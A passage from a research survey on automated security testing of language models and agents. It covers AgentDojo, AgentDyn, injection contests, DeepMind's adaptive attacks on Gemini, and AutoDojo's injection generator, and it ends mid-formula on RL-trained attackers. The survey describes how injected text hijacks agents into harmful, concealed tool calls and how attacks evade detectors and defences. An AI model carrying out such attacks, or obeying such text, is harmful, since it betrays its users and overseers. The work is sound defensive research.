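A model can also create a security problem while doing what the user asked, by writing a program that an attacker could break into. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) automates the construction of tests for this. It follows the design of BaxBench, an earlier benchmark of 28 scenarios built by security experts. In each scenario, the target writes the server side of a small web application. Functional tests check that the application works, and "exploits", programs that attempt a known type of attack, check that it is secure. Everything runs in an isolated container.

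AutoBaxBuilder starts by creating a scenario. An orchestrating model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, proposes an application unlike the existing ones and writes a formal specification of the requests the application accepts. Four different models then write reference solutions.

Next, the orchestrator lists the application's requirements and writes a functional test for each. When a solution fails a test, either of them could be wrong. A simple loop that edited both until they agreed might end with a faulty test and a solution tailored to it. AutoBaxBuilder guards against this in two phases:

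- In the first phase, the orchestrator repairs only the solutions. It sees their code and the execution logs but not the code of the tests, so it can't easily write a solution to fit a faulty test.
- In the second phase, it judges every pairing of a test with a solution, then merges these judgements into one verdict on whether the test or a solution is at fault. It makes changes only on the basis of the merged verdict.

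In one scenario, an application that draws small badges, the original test accepted only one exact output. Valid solutions differed slightly in their output, so the orchestrator replaced the test with a check of the required properties. If no solution passes all the final tests, the program discards the scenario.

The exploits need a different check, because an exploit is useless if it never succeeds or always reports success. The orchestrator runs each exploit on a reference solution and judges whether the result is right. It then writes a second version of that solution, repairing the weakness if the original had it and introducing it if not. It works from a plain description of the weakness, without seeing how the exploit works. The exploit enters the benchmark only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one. After five unsuccessful rounds of revision,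 the program discards the exploit.

To compare the results with experts' work, von Arx and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate new tests and exploits for BaxBench's 28 scenarios. The model had no web access and its training data predated BaxBench's release, so it could not have copied the originals. The new and original functional tests gave the same verdict on 80.9% of solutions. The team examined the four scenarios with the most disagreement and found two faulty tests and two ambiguous specifications in BaxBench.

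The generated exploits flagged more than twice as many solutions as the experts' exploits did. One author read all 71 generated exploits and found only one that was unsound, which suggests that there were few false alarms. In six scenarios, the generated exploits covered types of weakness that the experts had not tested for. Of the 2,227 solutions that passed both sets of functional tests, they missed 164 that BaxBench had flagged. In 74% of these cases, the orchestrator had written a suitable exploit but discarded it during refinement because it did not reliably separate secure code from insecure code. The strict filter therefore reduces false alarms but also causes some real weaknesses to be missed.

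The team had to exclude one class of exploit, those that try to exhaust a server's memory, from the main results. An application also uses a lot of memory when it handles many legitimate requests, and there is no clear line between that memory use and a weakness.

Four reviewers, three of them authors, then examined 12 scenarios more closely. They rated 98% of the functional tests as correctly implemented and 97% of the exploits as sound. They were less sure that the exploits would catch the same weakness in differently written code. They rated 71% of the exploits as having high coverage, but agreed with one another on only 23% of them.

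Generating a new scenario takes about two hours and costs just under $4. A person then spends about 15 minutes checking it, a twelfth of the three hours needed to write one from scratch. The team generated 40 new scenarios at three levels of difficulty. The best model they tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025, wrote working code for 83% of the tasks, but its code both worked and was secure for only 36%.

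### Turning ordinary agent tasks into security tests

Testing agents requires realistic files, tools and instructions, which are laborious to invent. OpenAI already had many tasks containing these, which it used to train its agents' ordinary skills. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) converted those tasks into adversarial ones. They paused each run at a point where the agent reads something an outsider could have written, such as an email, a web page or a downloaded file, let an attacker edit only that item, and then resumed the run.

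An agent's task might be to read three suppliers' emails and recommend the cheapest supplier. In the adversarial version, the attacker can rewrite the body of one email and tries to get the agent to delete a folder. The test separately records whether the agent deleted the folder and whether it still completed its original task.

The conversion is valid only if the attacker can do only what a real outsider could. The attacker may not edit privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. Programs and language models reject edits that break the rules, for example by using a format that the tool would never return. If the attacker replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts that the agent needs. Wallace and colleagues report that these checks are highly effective, but they assessed the checks only qualitatively and give no error rate. They use the converted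 tasks mostly to train models, including an attacker model.

The main advantage of this approach is that the security tests grow along with the ordinary ones, because a new kind of agent task can become a new kind of security test with little extra work.

### What people still do

All five systems automate the writing of cases, but they leave different work to people and check their cases in different ways.

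| System | What people supply | How it checks cases | What it selects for |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval | Taxonomy, seed prompts, rewriting rules | Filters for duplicates and harmless prompts | Prompts that draw unsafe answers |
| AutoBencher | Aims, and approval of each safety topic | Human review of the finished questions | Topics on which models fail |
| Jailbreak Distillation | Goals from an existing benchmark | A grader's verdict on each reply | Prompts that fool several models |
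| AutoBaxBuilder | A 15-minute review per scenario | Runs each exploit on secure and insecure code | A chosen number of functions per application |
| GPT-Red's converted tasks | Existing agent tasks and rules for the attacker | Programs and models that reject invalid edits | No selection at this stage |

### Errors by the generating model

Better models probably write better tests. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) had language models write new items for a test of commonsense reasoning, and one of the original test's authors rated them. Models that scored higher on the original test also tended to write more high-quality items (rank correlation 0.76). Although the study did not cover security tests, its result is a reason to generate them with a strong model and to expect error rates to fall over time.

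Selecting for difficulty concentrates the errors that remain in a benchmark. For example, a team might generate 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer key. Capable models answer 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, but their answers to the 50 faulty ones are all marked wrong. If the team keeps only the questions that models fail, it keeps 95 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, and the share of errors rises from 5% to 34%. Teams should therefore audit the final selection as well as the original pool.

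### Bias from the models used in construction

Task selection can also make a benchmark unfair to some models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two equally able models that each solve half of all tasks. If a builder keeps only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores 0%. A benchmark made of prompts that certain models failed is likewise biased against those models and possibly related ones.

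Jailbreak Distillation avoids direct bias against the models used in selection by reporting results on models that took no part in it. Zhang and colleagues also checked for bias against other models in the same families by rebuilding the benchmark once without the Llama models and once without the Gemma model. Attack success rates on the other members of each family fell by at most 1.6 percentage points, which suggests that this bias is small.

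The opposite worry is that a model might write tests that suit its own strengths. AutoBaxBuilder generated another 40 scenarios with an entirely different set of models, led by Gemini 3 Pro. The tested models ranked in nearly the same order on both benchmarks, with correlations above 0.9, and neither group of models did systematically better on the benchmark it had built. Each group had only four models, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

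The model that generates a test can affect the results even if it doesn't favour any of the models being tested. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that writes and runs test scenarios for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. When the researchers varied the model that wrote questions about politics, GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned more towards the Democrats than any other model's. They also varied the model that plays the user, in an experiment where some targets had a planted quirk. Most models drew the quirk out clearly, with a gap of about six points on a ten-point scale between targets with and without it. When GPT-5 played the user, the gap was one point. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish the full configuration along with any score.

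### Narrow variety

A benchmark can contain many cases but few distinct ideas. S-Eval's 220,000 prompts consist of 20,000 original prompts and ten rewrites of each. Jailbreak Distillation's most effective selection rule left out more than a fifth of the goals because prompts for easier goals filled the benchmark.

Bloom has an explicit diversity setting. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten separate scenarios and four variations on each. Reporting the number of separate scenarios would be useful for other benchmarks, since 50 tests of this kind provide less information than 50 unrelated ones. Measures such as coverage and versatility also help, but only within the taxonomy or list of goals that the builders started with.

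### Contamination and saturation

Contamination means that test material has entered a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memorization. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 could fill in a hidden answer from MMLU, a knowledge test, 57% of the time, well above chance. In security testing, a developer might train a model to refuse the published prompts while it still complies with the same requests when they are reworded.

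Pipelines that can generate new cases offer some protection against memorisation, but how much depends on which parts of the test they replace. Each edition of Jailbreak Distillation has new prompts, but they are based on the same 200 goals unless someone supplies new ones, so a model that has learned to recognise those goals could do well on every edition. AutoBaxBuilder replaces the whole scenario, which makes memorising harder.

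Keeping the test secret is another option, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it. Wohnig and colleagues propose a compromise in which the organisers keep current items secret, but retire a fixed share each round and publish them so that others can check their quality. They have built a prototype, but their position paper doesn't measure how much contamination the scheme prevents.

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all models score so close to the limit that their scores no longer distinguish them. Yuan and colleagues found that 11 of 17 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of AdvBench's requests in English. On S-Eval, the same models ranged from 34.2% to 87.6%. AutoBaxBuilder can raise the difficulty by specifying applications with more functions. On its hardest level, the share of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's code that was both working and secure fell to 25%. More capable models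 have come out since, and it is unclear whether the generator can keep producing harder cases that are still valid. Its reviewers judged only 79% of the new specifications to be unambiguous, and an unclear specification also lowers scores.

### Models judging models

If one model writes a test, another answers it and a third grades the answer, all three may miss the same problems. Among these systems, S-Eval has the greatest risk of this because its generator and grader are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen-14B-Chat. The grader is also used twice, first to remove harmless prompts and later to score the targets. If it mislabels the answers to a prompt as unsafe, that prompt stays in the benchmark and then counts against the targets. HarmBench uses a separate grader for the final score to limit this kind of error.

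Yuan and colleagues checked their grader against human labels. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe answers, was 92% in Chinese and 88% in English, compared with 78% and 72% for GPT-4 Turbo. But all the answers in that check came from Qwen-7B-Chat, a smaller model from the same family as the grader. The grader's scores for 12 models also had a correlation of 0.92 with those of Llama Guard 2, which comes from a different family. This is better evidence, but it supports the ranking of the models more than the exact scores, since two graders can rank models in the same order and both be too strict.

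Bloom's best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, but the comparison covered only 40 transcripts and came after the developers had studied the grader's mistakes and refined its instructions. As a precaution, the 2024 audit of model-written questions used a grader from a different model family than the one that generated the questions.

AutoBaxBuilder depends least on a model's opinion once the benchmark is finished. Some of its exploits, for example, place a random string in a file that outsiders should not be able to reach, and anyone can rerun them on a piece of code to check whether the attack retrieves the string. However, GPT-5 judged whether each exploit was fit for use, so its blind spots can still affect which weaknesses the benchmark covers.

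## Test environments for agents, and tests that adapt

HarmBench and the benchmarks that followed it grade a model's reply. An agent can do harm before it replies, for example by forwarding a file or paying a bill, and its final message to the user may not mention this. Testers therefore have agents carry out whole tasks in a simulated workplace, with an inbox, a bank account or a code repository that the agent can change, and then check what it changed.

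As with the email assistant earlier, a short program can often do the grading, but most other parts of testing become harder. Someone has to build the workplace, and a failed attack means nothing unless the agent is competent enough to finish a task. A useless agent may escape the attack only because it never finds the poisoned email.

### AgentDojo

Much of the later work on hijacked agents builds on the environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each workplace has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and a list of injection tasks, which are things an attacker might want, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace:

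40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases.

The current version has over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

The attacker's text goes into marked places in the data, such as the body of an email. For each user task, the developers also recorded a sequence of tool calls that solves it, so they can put the text where a competent agent will read it.

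Each user task has a program that compares the workplace before and after the run to check whether the agent did the job. Each injection task has a similar program that checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model graders because a text that can hijack the agent might also hijack a model that reads the transcript. They had the same worry about earlier benchmarks that used a language model to simulate the tools.

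The benchmark reports three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the best of the prepared injections, a note written to look like an important message from the user, succeeded in 47.7% of cases. Its success rate fell to about 23% when it addressed the wrong user or the wrong model. A simple defence called a tool filter reduced the success rate to 7.5%. The agent picks the tools it expects to need before it reads any outside data, and then loses access to the rest. This works because many user tasks only require reading, whereas most attacks require sending something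 or making a payment. The filter can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases, or when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

### AgentDyn

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan after reading something. A defence that fixes the plan at the start therefore loses little performance on AgentDojo, though it might lose much more in an office. The outside text in AgentDojo also rarely contains legitimate instructions, so a defence can do well by ignoring every instruction it finds there. Real web pages contain many useful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying.

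AgentDyn has 60 handwritten user tasks in three settings: shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily errands. Combined with 28 injection tasks, they make 560 test cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps and gives the agent 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow. AgentDyn places injections only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertising banner, whereas AgentDojo also allows them in the main text of an innocent person's website.

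Defences that had done well on AgentDojo mostly failed here, usually because they stopped the agent from working. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and the attack succeeded in 38% of cases. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything from outside, reduced both figures to zero. A detector from Protect AI also left the agent unable to complete any task. With Spotlighting, which marks outside text with delimiters and tells the model to distrust it, the agent completed 55% of the tasks, but attack success only fell to 28%. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to resist injections, had the best balance. It completed 55% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo.

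AgentDyn may err in the opposite direction from AgentDojo, because all its tasks depend on a stranger's instructions and no real workload is like that. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because they kept stopping to ask. This made the runs possible but removed a check that might have caught some attacks. The attack is AgentDojo's prepared injection, which they concede is weak against the latest models. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence about whether a defence leaves an agent usable than about whether it is secure.

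### Scenarios from a public contest

People can supply newer attacks than those in a benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in March and April 2025 in which participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the later contest that CAISI drew on, which had more than 400 participants. Its organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent uses tools such as email or a shop's order system, in 15 it works on code, and in 8 it operates a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Each scenario starts partway through a conversation, with one gap for the attacker to fill.

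An attack succeeded if the agent took a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, did not mention it to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 for concealment and any other criteria. The organisers used a threshold of 7, which they had not tuned on this data. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on the final message, so the reported attack success rate against it was 8.5%.

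That was the highest rate among the 13 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest at 0.5%. These are rates per attempt, so they look much lower than AgentDojo's rates per test case. But contestants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Contestants had more help than a real outside attacker would, since they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

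Dziemian and colleagues released the scenarios and the testing software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on the open model Qwen and on no closed model. They will run a set of 2,679 successful attacks for other researchers on request, and they plan to hold new contests every quarter so that the material doesn't become outdated.

### Why fixed injections mislead

The organisers replayed those 2,679 attacks on every model and found that results from a fixed set depend heavily on which model the attacks were collected from. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A tester who had collected attacks only from Qwen would have concluded that nobody could hijack Opus 4.5, although contestants had done so in 13 scenarios.

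Fixed injections also become less reliable as tests over time. Li and colleagues think many newer models have probably trained on the wording of AgentDojo's prepared injection, so they used somewhat older models for their main results. Detectors that learn from published injections share this contamination problem. Many of the image defences that researchers broke in 2018 had likewise looked strong against attacks that weren't adapted to them.

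Debenedetti and colleagues described AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add adaptive attacks, and warned that it is easy to build a defence against any single attack. Most researchers who proposed defences still tested them with the injections that came with AgentDojo.

### Google DeepMind's continuous testing

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the company tests its own models. The company continuously runs a set of automated attacks against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini. The team found its first successful injections by hand, but people could not keep up with new versions or handle the randomness of the results.

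In the published scenarios, a user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and later asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar entry that an attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if Gemini makes a working tool call that sends the private information to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the information or the conversation, so the same text has to work for many users. The team generated 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario, used some to develop the attack, and measured success on 500 others.

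Three methods generated the attacks. The first was TAP, the branching search from 2023, with a different score. Its original 1-to-10 rating of harmfulness didn't suit this task, because a tool call either happens or doesn't. The team instead measured how many characters separated the model's output from the tool call the attacker wanted, so a near miss scored better than an unrelated reply. In the second method, one model proposed attacks and another criticised them. The third added random tokens and kept those that made the tool call more likely. Without defences, at least one of the three methods succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of test conversations in every scenario, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop.

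Shi and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive testing on eight defences. The fixed tests replayed attacks developed on the undefended model, while the adaptive tests developed new attacks with each defence switched on. The adaptive attacks did as well or better in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, and the replayed attacks did better in the other eight. The team suspects that some defences make the feedback too noisy to guide the search for attacks while leaving the model just as vulnerable, as obfuscated gradients did with image classifiers.

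They also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks gave a less comfortable picture:

| Scenario, stealing a passport number | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Proposer and critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
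| Email | Random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Proposer and critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

The training lowered the average by 47 percentage points and helped even in the calendar scenario, whose tool it had not covered. But TAP still succeeded almost every time in that scenario. The team writes that without the adaptive tests it would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. Adding a written warning after the outside text cut TAP's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%, but the warning is an instruction not to reveal private information, so it could also block sharing that the user wants. All these figures are for the model without the further safeguards in the public product.

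### Twelve defences and a human contest

Five months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to other people's defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They took twelve published or commercial defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who may know how the defence works, as is usual in computer security. Against most of the twelve, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's prepared injection to 96% with the attack they chose.

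The attack on agents was an evolutionary search with up to 800 queries per scenario. A language model rewrote earlier attempts based on how the target responded, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and a program kept a varied pool of the best. The table gives the search's results on 80 AgentDojo cases for two of the four models. "Prepared" is AgentDojo's fixed injection, and "useful work" is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed when not under attack.

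| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prepared | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, prepared | GPT-5 Mini, search | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
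| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The prepared injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Anyone who tested a defence on that model with that injection would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the defence. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the agent's useful work by nearly half.

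The search worked better when the attacker model had a description of the defence, MELON, but did not need one. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls anyway. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without the description and 95% with it.

The twelve defences did not include any that fix the agent's plan before it reads outside data, such as CaMeL and the tool filter. Nasr and colleagues left these out because in most of these scenarios the plan doesn't depend on the data, so an injection is bound to fail. The paper is strong evidence against defences that rely on prompts, training or detectors, but it doesn't cover those that restrict what the agent can do.

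The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked AgentDojo cases for prizes. Contestants and the search both attempted 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. That comparison favours people, because it sets a single run of the search against up to several hundred contestants. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the search beat the other two. Later work compares newer attacker models, including GPT-Red, with human testers.

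Success rates from open contests can be misleading. In this contest, attacks on five of six models had a higher success rate per submission with PromptGuard installed than without it. This probably reflects who entered each challenge and what they had already learned, since a filter is unlikely to have made the agents easier to hijack. AgentDojo's state checks were also sometimes wrong, and the organisers had people rule on appeals.

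### AutoDojo: a benchmark that rewrites its own attacks

The search by Nasr and colleagues tests whether a determined attacker can break a defence. It is less suited to routine testing, because their strongest results used the defence's internal scores and human judgement about which attack to use. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) was designed to be an adaptive test that others could easily run. It keeps the workplaces, tasks and state checks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but replaces the prepared injections with a generator that writes new ones for each combination of agent and defence.

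#### What the attacker knows

The threat model deliberately limits what the attacker can do and know. The attacker can insert text in at least one place that the agent will read, such as a hotel review, but can't change the rest of the document. The attacker can't see the agent's weights, internal scores or reasoning, and doesn't know which defence is running, though the main families of defence are public knowledge. The only feedback is the number of successes. An attacker trying to divert payments, for instance, can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed.

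The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, either. One planted review may reach an agent that is comparing prices and another that is making a booking. AutoDojo therefore scores a candidate text x over a set C of user tasks that all lead the agent to the same place:

S(x) = number of tasks c in C during which the agent carries out the attacker's goal after reading x.

Suppose ten tasks involve the same review. A text that works in six of them scores 6, and one that works in only one scores 1. If the tester had tried each text on a single task, both might have succeeded, in which case the search could not have ranked the better one higher.

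#### The loop

The generator starts with injections from existing attacks, including AgentDojo's prepared one. It runs them, ranks them on a leaderboard by score, and then repeats three steps:

1. Diagnosis. A language model called the optimiser reads the leaderboard, considers why some texts did better than others and what type of defence might explain it, and recommends a direction.
2. Generation. The optimiser writes one new injection, usually by revising a leading entry or combining two. If recent attempts have stopped improving, it has to change its approach.
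3. Feedback. The program inserts the text, runs the defended agent on every task in C and adds the result to the leaderboard.

After six rounds, the program returns the best new text. The loop resembles PAIR, but its score is based on the agent's actions over several tasks rather than a grader's rating of one reply. Because the defence runs throughout, the texts adapt to it even though the optimiser has no information about which defence is in use.

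Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the optimiser. They tested ten defences on five models with 389 AgentDojo cases, leaving out the office suite because in more than half of its cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, the most vulnerable of the five:

| Defence | How it works | Useful work | Prepared injection | AutoDojo |
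|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each outside text | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text with delimiters | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Detects and removes suspicious sentences | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Detects and removes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detects and removes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
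| DataFilter | A language model rewrites the text without injections | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Rules limit which tool calls the agent can make | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Checks each action against a plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Runs a fixed program and tracks where data came from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from outside text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

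PIGuard had completely stopped the prepared injection on all five models. With AutoDojo's texts, the attack success rate rose to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, about 5% on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. PIGuard looks for sentences that read like commands, and the new texts could pass as ordinary document content.

Rewording the attacks didn't help against Progent, because it checks the agent's actions, not the text. A language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, and fixed rules block everything else. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time against Progent on all five models. These rates may be slightly too low because, to save money, the team developed the attacks against a version of Progent that used a cheaper model, then tested them on the standard version. On AgentDojo, Progent lowered task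 completion by 3 to 11 percentage points. On AgentDyn, it was nearly unusable, reducing GPT-4o-mini's task completion from 46.7% to 6.7%.

ROPE had the best balance on AgentDyn, with 43.3% useful work and an attack success rate of 2.9% on the same model. ROPE and AutoDojo share some researchers, including AutoDojo's first author, so an independent test would be useful.

The model mattered more than most defences. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence had an attack success rate of 1.8% under AutoDojo, lower than GPT-4o-mini with any defence except CaMeL.

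#### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside text. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to a given one. Other requests give the action but leave details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The vaguest requests leave even the action to outside text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

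Against GPT-4o-mini defended by PIGuard, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user's request was fully specified, 31.1% when it left out details and 54.2% when it left the action open. The order was the same with no defence and the prepared injection (43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5%), so the generator did not create the pattern. If the user has told the agent to do whatever a document says, an attacker's addition to the document needn't look like a command. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, the success rate did not rise in this way and stayed at or below 11% for every type of request.

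The evidence for the vaguest requests is limited. AgentDojo has four such tasks in the tested workplaces, which make 24 cases, so the 54.2% success rate represents 13 successes. AgentDyn has 114 such cases. Its shopping and GitHub tasks showed the same pattern, but its daily errands did not, where success rates on undefended GPT-4o-mini were above 66% for every type of request.

#### How far to trust the numbers

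AutoDojo sometimes succeeds less often than the prepared injection, as in the first row of the table. The program must return a new text even if one of the starting texts was better, because the developers wanted to measure what generation adds. A real attacker would use whichever text worked. On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prepared injection succeeded in 50.4% of cases and AutoDojo in 34.7%, so a tester who reported only the adaptive figure would understate the risk by at least 15.7 percentage points.

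The results for PIGuard varied little with the setup. Two other optimisers reached 24.9% and 26.2%, and doubling the number of rounds raised the rate from 28.0% to 30.8%. Giving the optimiser PIGuard's internal scores and the reason each attempt had failed lowered the rate to 23.4%. The optimiser then focused on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent was less likely to follow. With the same number of runs, AutoDojo beat four earlier adaptive attacks against every defence except DRIFT and ROPE, where it tied with one of the four. The team ran each experiment only once, so small differences mean little.

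Attacks against the PIGuard detector succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, and 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash in AutoDojo. The two studies used different models, cases and attackers. The attacker in the tests by Nasr and colleagues had up to 800 queries to break a single scenario and could see the detector's confidence, while AutoDojo's had six rounds to find one text that works for many users. Calling a test "adaptive" therefore doesn't fully describe it, and a success rate reported without the attacker's budget and knowledge can be as misleading as one from a fixed injection.

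### Fixed and adaptive tests together

Fixed tests cost little, anyone can repeat them, and every target gets the same text. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through the same four AgentDojo workplaces. The comparison would be much harder to interpret if each model had faced different attacks. A developer who changes a model every week can rerun old attacks each time and see at once whether a repaired weakness has come back.

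Adaptive tests cost more than static ones, and their results are noisier. Ma and colleagues could afford to test only two models on AgentDyn, and the results of the search by Nasr and colleagues varied a good deal from run to run. A low attack success rate can also mean that the search was poor, and two laboratories with different optimisers may get different results for the same product.

A test that uses an old, published injection is most informative when the injection works, because that is enough to show the target is weak. If the injection fails, the tester has learned very little, and an adaptive test is worth running. An adaptive test is most informative when it fails to break the target, which is better evidence of security, but only against attackers with a similar budget. As Nasr and colleagues point out, evaluators can't prove that a defence is robust, and the most they can do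 is try hard to break it and fail.

In practice, researchers combine fixed and adaptive tests. AutoDojo keeps the tasks and state checks fixed and regenerates only the injections, so different defences are still scored on the same tasks. Its developers also released a library of finished injections for people who can't afford to run the search. Dziemian and colleagues let people adapt their attacks to each model, then save the successful ones as a fixed set that can be replayed, which they intend to replace regularly. Jailbreak Distillation builds a similar set for chatbots from automated attacks. AgentDojo has an option that counts a case as a failure if any of several injections works. The same rule could be applied to old and new attacks together, which would prevent an adaptive attacker from scoring worse than one who reuses an existing injection.

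## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

PAIR, TAP and AutoDojo run a new search for each target or task. The model that writes the attacks learns only from attempts in the current search, and its weights don't change. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so what the attacker learns in one test carries over to the next. The trade-off resembles AdvGAN's with images. Training takes a lot of compute, but the trained attacker can write an attack for a new task without another search.

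Perez and colleagues trained attackers with reinforcement learning in 2022, but their most successful attacker had severe mode collapse. Much of the later research is about training attackers that succeed without repeating themselves.

### What earns a reward

A grader turns the target's response to each test input into a number, the reward. In tests for toxic replies, the reward is usually a classifier's score. In tests of agent hijacking, it is often 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise.

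The reward has to match the attacker's goal closely. GCG and AutoDAN score a jailbreak by how likely the target is to begin its reply by agreeing. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) argues that this score works poorly for prompt injection, because an agent can sound compliant without making the tool call the attacker wants.

Several recent attackers learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each task, the attacker writes a group of K attacks, and the algorithm compares each attack's reward r with the rest of the group:

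advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of ten attacks succeeds, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the successful attack has an advantage of 3 and each failure has an advantage of −0.33. If all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

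### Why success alone leads to repetition

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for mode collapse. First, reinforcement learning makes successful test cases more and more likely until the attacker writes little else. Second, the reward doesn't encourage new test cases, so even an attacker that still varies its output can keep returning to a few that have worked before. For example, if a known question works 90% of the time and untried ones work 20% of the time on average, repeating the known question gives a higher expected reward.

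Their remedy was to pay the attacker for novelty as well. For an input x and a reply y, the attacker maximises

R(y) − β·KL − λ·log π(x) + Σ wᵢ·Bᵢ(x).

- R(y) is the toxicity of the target's reply.
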